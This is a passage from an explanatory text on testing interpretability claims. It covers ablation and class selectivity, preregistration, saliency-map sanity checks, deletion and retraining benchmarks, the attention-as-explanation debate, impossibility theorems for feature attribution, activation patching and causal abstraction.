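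$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If $v$ is 1 for one neuron and 0 for all the others, this is the same as ablating that neuron. The two experiments therefore differ only in the choice of $v$, which makes the comparison fair.

This version doesn't quite separate necessity from sufficiency, although Leavitt and Morcos say it does. Both experiments remove something, which shows only whether the network can do without it. Testing whether curve neurons are sufficient would require keeping them and removing the rest. The "average" and "strong" versions also rely on ablating a trained network, a method Leavitt and Morcos had criticised earlier that year.

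### Do networks need class-selective neurons?

Their criticism came from a study of class selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to one class of images, such as cats, more than to others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured it with an index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{max}}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.3 on everything else scores 0.5. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.)

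Ablation studies have cast doubt on the claim that a network recognises cats because it has neurons that respond selectively to cats. Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that highly selective neurons were no more important than neurons with no obvious meaning, and perhaps less. Later results were mixed. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the finding for single neurons, but selectivity looked mildly useful when they ablated many neurons together. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating a class-selective neuron lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the class it responded to. Gains on other classes could hide this loss in the overall accuracy.

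Ablation has two weaknesses. If ten neurons carry the same information, removing one changes little, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the information is unimportant. Also, training adjusted all the other weights while the neuron was present, so removing it afterwards shows how this network performs without it, but not whether a network could have learned the task without such neurons.

Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained new networks under pressure to be more or less selective. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and they added a term to it:

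$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average } SI$$

When $\alpha$ is negative, selectivity increases the loss, so training reduces selectivity. A positive $\alpha$ does the opposite. They reasoned that reducing selectivity should raise accuracy if selectivity was harming the network, lower accuracy if the network depended on it, and have no effect if it was irrelevant.

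The researchers trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on a collection of small photographs. Its accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% as average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Accuracy was back to about its starting level at a selectivity of 0.12, and it got worse as they pushed selectivity below 0.10. A smaller network lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when they cut its selectivity by a factor of about 20. Even the smallest increase in selectivity they tried lowered accuracy, although they had expected an increase to help or make no difference.

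The networks might have satisfied the penalty by moving selectivity out of single neurons and into combinations of them. To check this, the researchers searched for the weighted combination of neurons with the most class selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two layers they examined, where it hardly changed.

Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity in single neurons is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to classify images well. With Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, they later narrowed that conclusion in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), which used a larger network, ResNet-50, and a larger set of photographs. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data, then fell in the early and middle layers. A strong penalty on selectivity in those layers permanently reduced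 accuracy if it was applied from the start and kept on, but made little difference if it began after the first pass or later. The network seemed to need class-selective neurons, but only briefly, and the researchers regard those that remain in the early and middle layers as leftovers. In the last group of layers, however, ablating class-selective neurons did more damage throughout training than ablating random ones.

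These results concern image classifiers that are small by current standards, and they don't tell us what language models need. They do show that "networks need class-selective neurons" was too coarse a claim, because the answer depends on the layer and the stage of training. Ablation is still the right experiment for finding out what a finished model uses to produce an output, even if another model could have learned to do without it.

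### From testable to systematic

People can still test a testable claim badly. Whether the testing is systematic depends on how they choose the experiments and count the results. If the bank's auditor changes one refused applicant's postcode and the model then approves the application, she has run a real test but learned little about the other applicants.

In a systematic test, she would write down beforehand that changing the postcode to one from an approved area will reverse at least 90% of refusals. She would draw 500 refused applications at random and change the postcode on each. An unstable model might reverse its decision after *any* change, so as a baseline she would also submit a second copy of each application with only the house number changed. She would report the percentage of refusals reversed in each case and state that her claim covers only this version of the model and applicants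 like last year's.

Random sampling prevents a researcher from presenting only the successes. If an account is right in only one case out of four, a researcher who looks through 40 cases should still find about ten good ones to print. A larger sample also puts a tighter limit on the failure rate. If 20 random cases all turn out as predicted, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because an account with that failure rate would pass all 20 tests about one time in twenty ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). If 500 random cases all turn out as predicted, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.6%.

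Fixing the outcome in advance also prevents researchers from picking whichever measure happened to give a positive result. Suppose a researcher tries 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a positive result by luck. The chance of at least one positive result is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, so if she chooses the measure afterwards, she will probably have a positive result to report even if there is no real effect. She can also use a more demanding baseline than a changed house number, for example the same network with random weights.

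### A neuron for "doctor" or for "male"

Even a large random sample can fail to distinguish between two explanations if every case in it follows the same pattern. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't reveal the doctor's sex, but Spanish grammar requires a masculine or feminine form, and the model used the masculine "el". We might suspect that it did so because of the profession.

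Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes the output "el", and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron is active for all of these men and for nobody else. It might encode "doctor" or "male", and no number of similar sentences would show which. Only people who break the pattern can separate the two readings. They also separate two others that Lee and colleagues don't discuss:

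| What the neuron encodes | A female doctor | A male teacher |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctor" | Active | Inactive |
| "Male" | Inactive | Active |
| Both at once | Inactive | Inactive |
| Either one | Active | Active |

"The doctor said she was late" and "The teacher said he was late" would therefore be enough to tell all four readings apart. Lee and colleagues offer the sentence "the doctor is the man", but all four readings predict activity for it because it describes a male doctor, so it would not distinguish them.

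They also hold that if the neuron encodes "male", its role in choosing "el" doesn't imply bias. That is true when the sentence gives the person's sex, but the stethoscope sentence doesn't. If a "male" neuron is active there, an earlier part of the network has already represented the doctor as male, possibly because of the profession. A researcher could replace "doctor" with "nurse", leaving the sex unstated, and see whether the neuron stays active.

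Lee and colleagues use the example to argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A reproducible method finds the same mechanism across runs and despite small changes to the input. A predictive claim specifies what will happen under untested conditions. They aren't entirely consistent about the difference between reproducibility and prediction. In one passage, a reading must hold outside the training pattern to be reproducible, but in another, both readings of the neuron count as reproducible and only their predictions distinguish them. The second version is more useful because it explains why repeating an experiment isn't enough.

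The problem also occurs in real models. Lee and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to study how a language model refuses requests. A feature linked to refusal in chat-formatted text did not generalise to ordinary web text. Other interventions affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one.

A good account of a model's internals could reveal a fault before anyone has seen it. If nobody had thought of gender bias in translation, a researcher who found that a model's internal patterns for professions and genders overlapped could still predict errors in translating sentences about female doctors, then write such sentences to check. Lee and colleagues add that she would have to commit to one measure of overlap, such as the angle between the patterns, because different measures predict different failures. They rate four families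 of methods, including sparse autoencoders, and conclude that none yet meets all three standards. Their twelve ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and five are "maybe".

### How often researchers do this

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) looked for such standards in 617 explainable-AI papers from three large machine-learning conferences. They used a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve, and 11% included a study with users. These figures are rough. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 70% to 97%. The survey also recorded only what papers claimed and did not assess the quality of their tests.

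They also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, mostly academics. To check an explanation, 44% had compared it with expert knowledge, the most common method. As Jacovi and Goldberg had warned, this comparison measures plausibility. Another 15% hadn't checked but thought the explanations were probably correct because they matched their expectations, and 9% hadn't checked and weren't sure. About three-quarters still said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, though people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey.

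Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a five-point checklist for papers, and the second point is whether any experiment could refute the main claim. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, accepts that a good paper may not meet all five points, but suggests that researchers consider removing claims that aren't easily falsifiable. One objection is that researchers advanced deep learning by trying methods first and developing theory later. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that people could see deep learning improve because its predictions became more accurate, whereas explanation research has no comparable measure.

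A stricter practice is preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they run the experiment. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) discusses an objection from Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The paper argues that low cost makes registration more necessary. The short running time supports this argument, because at 30 seconds each, a researcher could try the 20 measures described earlier in ten minutes. Researchers can still cheat by experimenting first and registering afterwards, so the paper also recommends that they disclose their pilot tests.

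Some interpretability researchers have started to preregister their studies. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's initial training, fixed its measures, thresholds and predictions before the relevant data existed, or at least before anyone had read them. It also listed results that would count decisively against its hypotheses. Seven of these applied, and two occurred. If an instrument or an intervention failed a validity check, the affected prediction counted as neither a pass nor a failure.

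*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) concerns a geometric property of sparse-autoencoder features in Google's Gemma model. Its plan specified in advance how large an effect had to be to matter, and its subtitle includes the phrase "a preregistered reversal". *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares the internal representations of different models, lists every registered prediction with its outcome, including the failures. Ten of the registered files aren't in its public record yet, so outsiders can't check everything. In a neighbouring field, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) registered 14 predictions about merging trained models. Seven held, four failed and three had split results.

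These papers are too few to show how common the practice is, but the failures are encouraging because they show that the predictions were risky. Registering a weak claim doesn't make it stronger, however. For example, the prediction that a network contains feature-selective neurons would almost certainly come true.

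## Do heatmaps and importance scores describe the model?

Feature attribution assigns a number to every word or pixel. These numbers mean different things in different methods, so before we can test them, we have to work out what each method's numbers predict.

### How the methods calculate a score

A gradient score predicts only the effect of a tiny change to the input. If a bank approves everyone who earns over £30,000 and refuses everyone else, an extra pound makes no difference to someone earning £24,000 or £45,000. The gradient for income is therefore zero for both people, even though income alone determines the bank's decision.

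Integrated gradients deal with this by comparing the input $x$ with a baseline $\bar{x}$, such as a black image, and adding up the gradients of the model's output $f$ along the straight line between them:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)\,d\alpha$$

The line from an income of £0 to £45,000 crosses the threshold, so income now gets the credit. Other variants mostly aim to produce clearer heatmaps. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for several noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers. GradCAM takes gradients at a late layer that keeps only a coarse map of the image, so it marks regions instead of single pixels.

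LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, computes importance scores without gradients. It makes many altered copies of one input, for example by deleting random words, runs the model on all of them, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. The weights are the scores, and they predict how the model would respond to similar inputs, provided the weighted sum approximates the model well for those inputs.

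SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. It starts from the model's average output and reveals the features of one input in every possible order. Each feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is revealed. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output.

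"Revealing" a feature can mean two things, which give different scores. Suppose the bank that decides by postcode alone approves 60% of all applicants but only 20% of those who earn about £24,000, because most of them live in the refused postcodes. One version of SHAP averages over real applicants with the same income. Revealing a refused applicant's income then lowers the expected approval rate from 0.6 to 0.2, and revealing her postcode lowers it to 0. In the opposite order, the postcode lowers it from 0.6 to 0 and the income adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives income a score of −0.2 and postcode −0.4. Another version puts her income into other people's applications and leaves their postcodes alone. This doesn't change the decisions, so income scores 0 and postcode −0.6. Both sets of scores add up to −0.6, but an applicant who saw the −0.2 might well look for a better-paid job,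 even though a higher income wouldn't change the bank's decision.

### Randomising what the network learned

If a heatmap describes what a network learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. First, they made heatmaps for Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, then replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the output layer and making new heatmaps at each stage. Second, they trained networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images, so they had learned no real connection between images and labels.

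| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Integrated gradients; gradient multiplied by input | Outline stays visible, signs change | Outline stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Visible change, but most of the digit still lights up |

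Integrated gradients gave a mixed result because it multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero, so with a black baseline their scores are zero whatever the network does, and the digit's shape always appears. The signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, do depend on the weights. With signs included, the correlation between the pixel rankings before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random, even though a person could still make out a bird in the heatmap.

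Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any network. Its pictures closely resembled some of the heatmaps. A highlighted outline of the bird may therefore come from the photograph alone, though a reader will probably take it as evidence that the network relied on the bird.

A method that fails these tests is poorly suited to debugging a network, but passing them is only weak evidence that a method describes the model. A program that scattered dots over the image, using the weights to seed its random numbers, would pass easily. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) is typical of how people use the test. It found that its heatmaps changed a lot after randomisation and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but this result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

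*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the images, so a failure can also mislead. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked different from those for a random network. In a picture of a single bird, by contrast, even a random network may respond most strongly to the bird, so two similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the network. This is a fair defence, although Nie and colleagues had already argued on theoretical grounds that guided backpropagation partly just reconstructs its input.

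### Deleting the important words

A more direct approach is to delete the parts with high scores and see what happens. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of seven text datasets for testing explanations, defined two measures. Let $m(x)$ be the model's confidence in its answer to the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation ranks highest:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r)$$

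$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r \text{ alone})$$

Suppose a model is 0.90 confident that a film review is negative. Without the top-ranked words its confidence falls to 0.40, and with those words alone it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, so the words made a large difference. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so they were nearly enough by themselves. (Confusingly, a *lower* sufficiency score is better.) Both scores need a baseline. If deleting the same number of random words also lowered confidence to 0.40, the explanation would be no better than chance.

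DeYoung and colleagues deleted between 1% and 50% of the words and averaged the results. Some of their comprehensiveness scores were:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Fact-checking | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| Reports of medical trials | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

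LIME does well on the first three, but it has an advantage because it computes its scores in the same way as the test, by altering the text and observing the output. On the medical reports, where the model performed poorly, hardly any method beat random scores. Yet attention scores (the weights a model gives to different words) agreed far better than random scores with the evidence human readers had marked in those reports, at 0.506 compared with 0.014. Someone who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have picked attention scores, even though they failed the deletion test.

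People can also game these measures. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) wrapped a model in a program that detects whether words are missing and adjusts the output accordingly. On the medical reports, with a different model, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.66 for LIME and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random scores, without changing the model's accuracy. The trick works because texts with words missing look different from normal texts, which is a problem even when nobody is gaming the measures.

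### Deleting and retraining

If a network trained on whole photographs becomes less accurate when parts of them are greyed out, we can't tell whether it lost important information or just handles unfamiliar images badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced 90% of the pixels at random with an average colour. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the damaged photographs, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

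Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image and trains networks from scratch. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall faster than it does when pixels are deleted at random. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each condition.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random deletion at every level from 10% to 90%. They also did no better than an edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants did far better than random deletion. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects but couldn't explain why they worked so well.

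A method may do worse than random because deleting pixels along the edges of a bird leaves a bird-shaped pattern of grey, which a new network can learn to read. Smooth maps that remove whole regions wouldn't leave such a clue. Later results fit this explanation. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs and found that GradCAM did well, while removing the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation made no difference to accuracy until 70% of the pixels had gone. Blurring the maps from the paper's own method improved their score to about GradCAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD. It also lists many studies that have relied on ROAR,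 some as recent as 2025.

*GANMEX* (2020) points out a deeper limitation of ROAR. ROAR measures new networks, so it tells us more about which features matter in the dataset than about which ones the original network used. Suppose the bank deletes the postcodes and trains a new model. The new model could use income as a stand-in for postcode and make many of the same decisions, so its accuracy might barely fall. ROAR would then rate an explanation poorly even if it correctly named postcode as the cause. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and recommend deleting more and more of the input to look for a sudden drop in accuracy. That helps to find redundancy, but it doesn't show which of two redundant features the first model relied on.

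### What would refute an attention map?

Many language-processing networks contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight and combines information from the words in proportion to those weights. The weights add up to 1, and researchers often displayed them as a heatmap to show which words mattered. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed two conditions for interpreting the weights this way. The weights should roughly match other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output.

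Jain and Wallace tested mainly recurrent networks, which read a text in order and were common before today's language models. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking. For a simpler network that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65. The second condition often failed as well. The network gave one hostile review a 1% chance of being positive, with most of the attention on "waste". They found a different set of attention weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same 1%. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both have been responsible.

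Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this was the wrong experiment. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the attention weights by hand, separately for each review, so nobody had shown that a trained network would produce the new weights. In a long review, hundreds of different weightings can also lead to the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention provides *an* explanation, and that the existence of another doesn't refute it.

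The two sides disagree about which result should count against an attention map. Jain and Wallace require only that other attention weights produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter want a complete network, trained normally except for a reward for unusual attention, that gives the same outputs with different attention weights. They also want those weights to differ by more than they would if the same network were trained again.

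Wiegreffe and Pinter built such networks, and the weights did differ, though less dramatically than the handmade ones. They then gave the weights to a simple model that looked at words one at a time. If the alternative weights were equally good explanations, they should have been equally useful. On film reviews, the original weights gave a score of 0.905 and the alternatives 0.700. The original weights also scored clearly higher on two other datasets, but on records of patients with anaemia the alternatives did just as well (0.932 against 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some tasks didn't need attention. Fixing all the weights to be equal lowered the score on news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention couldn't explain much there.

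Their reply rebuts the argument from handmade weights, but they accepted the evidence that attention agrees poorly with other measures of importance, and that evidence seems more damaging to the heatmaps. When a recurrent network assigns attention, its representation of each word already contains information from the neighbouring words. The weight on "waste" may therefore reflect the whole sentence. Deleting the word tests whether the word itself mattered, without any argument about alternative weights.

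The same caution applies to newer models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model that didn't always follow an instruction to avoid a certain word. In cases where the model had a strong tendency to use the word, attention to it averaged 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. We couldn't have predicted from an attention map whether the model would follow the instruction. The paper notes that attention weights show where information is routed, not whether the model uses it.

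### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several scoring methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One remembered a refused loan where one method scored bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another scored it as a reason against.

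The researchers compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four based on gradients. One of their measures is the share of top features that two methods have in common, so if two lists of five share three features, agreement is 0.6. Another counts only features in the same position on both lists. They also calculated correlations between whole rankings.

For a network that assessed criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For a network that sorted news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, agreement between methods depended on the size of the pieces they scored. LIME and SHAP, which scored large patches, had a correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation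 of 0.001.

Two methods may disagree because they measure different things, so disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong. Agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Integrated gradients nearly always agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the formulas are so similar that both could easily have the same flaw. In practice, users don't know how to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues asked people which of two they would rely on, 86% of the answers about resolving disagreements either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

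One response is to train the model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes the amount of disagreement an adjustable setting in training. This might help if it produces a simpler model, because all the common methods work when a model is simple enough. But two methods can agree on wrong scores, so someone would still have to test the scores against the model.

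Correlated features also cause disagreement between models. If the bank trains its model twice, one copy might rely on postcode and the other on income, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stable from one to the next, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. The two copies rely on different features, so a ranking that is faithful to both has to change between them. A bank that retrains its model every month should therefore expect its explanations to change, even if its decisions hardly do.

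### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about one model at a time, for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and people often cite such properties as reasons to trust these methods.

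Suppose income is the only feature in the bank's model, and the model gives an approval score of 0.5 at both a baseline income of £20,000 and the applicant's income of £40,000. Completeness then requires the importance score for income to be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. But between the two incomes, the approval score might have stayed flat, dropped to 0.2 and started climbing again, or risen to 0.8 and started falling. The importance score is 0 in all three cases, even though a pay rise would make no difference to the applicant in the first, help her in the second and hurt her in the third.

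The theorem extends this to any number of features. Pick any two rival accounts of how the model responds to small or moderate changes in one feature, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts". There are models that fit each account and receive exactly the same score. So whatever rule a person uses to choose between the accounts from the score alone,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

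Specificity is the guaranteed chance of accepting the first account when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the second account is true. A coin toss gets 0.5 for both, and no rule can guarantee a better combination.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the range of changes we're asking about, as it nearly always does. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The scores are reliable for a model that is a plain weighted sum, because it lacks this flexibility.

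The theorem doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about any particular network. It is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the awkward models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small networks on eight standard datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the results with what the scores suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. (The image test was harsh, because it changed single pixels, and few people read a heatmap one pixel at a time.)

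These mistakes can matter in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded an eligibility rule had no effect on survival because its SHAP-style scores were near zero, but scores near zero don't establish that.

### Where the scores are still useful

A defender of these methods could fairly say that critics fault them for not answering questions they weren't designed to answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough change to the input, the gradient always distinguishes a feature that matters from one that doesn't. SHAP divides the gap between one output and the average output among the input features, which is a legitimate thing to calculate. GradCAM passed the randomisation tests and did well when researchers retrained networks. The problem arises when a bank gives an applicant a SHAP score and she reads it as advice, which SHAP wasn't designed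 to give.

The surest way to learn what a particular change would do is still to make it and run the model, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can't change by more than the feature does, and we want to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by 0.01. Their formula gives the chance of detecting a real effect with $n$ random trials as

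$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n = 1 - 0.6^n$$

Five trials are enough for a 92% chance, with no false alarms. For ten features that might act together, the number of trials rises to roughly 20,000, and it grows exponentially with the number of features. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, so nobody can try every combination. A heatmap can be useful for suggesting a few regions to alter first, even if it is often wrong, because running the model on the altered photographs will show which suggestions were wrong.

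## How is an account of a model's internal mechanism tested?

To test a claim about what happens inside a network, such as "Claude first works out that Dallas is in Texas", researchers have to change something inside the network. Altering a photograph and running the model again only tests a claim about the input. Researchers can try to read the step from the activations, but to find out whether the network uses it, they have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

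### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

To find out whether activations contain some fact, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the fact from the activations. Suppose they train one to predict each applicant's income from the activations of the bank's model, which decides by postcode alone. The probe will probably do quite well. Incomes cluster by area, so any activation that carries the postcode also carries information about income. A researcher who expected the model to use income would wrongly take this result as confirmation.

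A perfect probe has the same problem. Here is a tiny network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with three neurons:

$$h_1 = c, \qquad h_2 = a+b, \qquad h_3 = a+b, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_3$$

A probe can read $a+b$ from both $h_2$ and $h_3$ without error, so its results don't distinguish them. But the output doesn't depend on $h_2$, so setting $h_2$ to 1,000 doesn't change the answer. For this reason, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) argues that researchers should verify what a representation does by intervening on it. Probes are still useful for deciding where to intervene, since a large network has too many places to try them all.

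### Copying an activation from one run to another

The standard intervention is activation patching:

1. Run the network on one input, the base, and note the output.
2. Run it on a second input, the source, and save the activation under test.
3. Run the base again, but overwrite that activation with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the new output with what the explanation predicted.

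Copying a value is less disruptive than setting it to zero, because a copied value has at least occurred on a real input. Setting it to zero could change the output merely by putting the network in an unfamiliar state, as greying out photographs did.

A careful researcher copies values in both directions between a successful run and a failed one, because each direction can miss neurons that the other finds. If either of two neurons can produce the right answer by itself, copying a value from the failed run into one of them in the successful run changes nothing, so this test misses the duplicate just as ablation does. Copying a value from the successful run into either neuron in the failed run restores the right answer. If the network needs both neurons, copying a failed value into either one breaks the answer, but copying a successful value into only one doesn't restore it.

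Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) want interpretability to avoid "just-so" stories that have no connection with the model's workings. In *Causal Abstraction*, they require an explanation to be a small program with its own intermediate steps. The researcher tests it with an interchange intervention, which replaces an intermediate value with the value it takes on a different input. The researcher makes the same swap in the program and in the network, and the two outputs should agree.

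The usual example is a network that adds three numbers. Someone claims that it computes $a+b$ first, stores the result in a particular place, and then adds $c$. To test this, we take a base input, (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6, and a source input, (4, 5, 6), which sums to 15. In the claimed algorithm, replacing the base's 1 + 2 = 3 with the source's 4 + 5 = 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the claim is right, copying the supposed $a+b$ activation from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12 too, which is not the correct sum for either input.

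These particular numbers make a weaker test than they seem to. Every number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so swapping *any* two of them raises the total by 6. A network that computed $b+c$ first would also answer 12. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an informal introduction to the method, happens to use the base (1, 3, 5) instead, which separates the possibilities:

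| What the copied activation holds | Output with base (1, 2, 3) | Output with base (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 12 | 14 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 12 |
| $a+c$ | 12 | 13 |
| $c$ alone | 9 | 10 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 9 |

One swap is only one piece of evidence, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network and the program agree}}{\text{all swaps tried}}$$

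This is still the usual score in work such as *PLOT* (2026). It can expose a fault in a network whose ordinary answers are all correct. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes two true-or-false values and answers correctly on all four possible inputs. With 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs and two intermediate variables in the program, 32 swaps are possible. The network's output differs from the program's after six of them, so the score is 26/32, or 81.25%.

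That score sounds better than it is. In eight of the 32 swaps the base and the source are the same input, so nothing changes and a network that answers correctly can't fail. Many other swaps may also leave the correct answer unchanged. If the question is "Are both values true?", replacing one of the values changes the correct answer for only a quarter of the pairs, so a neuron with no effect on the output would score 75%. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) acknowledges that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate. A researcher can therefore inflate the score by including many pairs where the answer shouldn't change. Scoring rival accounts on the same pairs helps, and the paper does this layer by layer for a version of the small language model GPT-2 that had learned to add three numbers.

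Large networks rarely keep a quantity like $a+b$ in a single neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore swaps a direction that can run across many neurons. In the simplest case, with one direction $v$ of length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big((h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\cdot v\big)\,v$$

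The activation takes its value along $v$ from the source and keeps everything else from the base. An algorithm searches for the direction $v$ whose swaps best match the program's predictions. This search can itself mislead, because it selects a direction for producing the predicted output, regardless of how the swap produces it.

### Testing what the explanation leaves out

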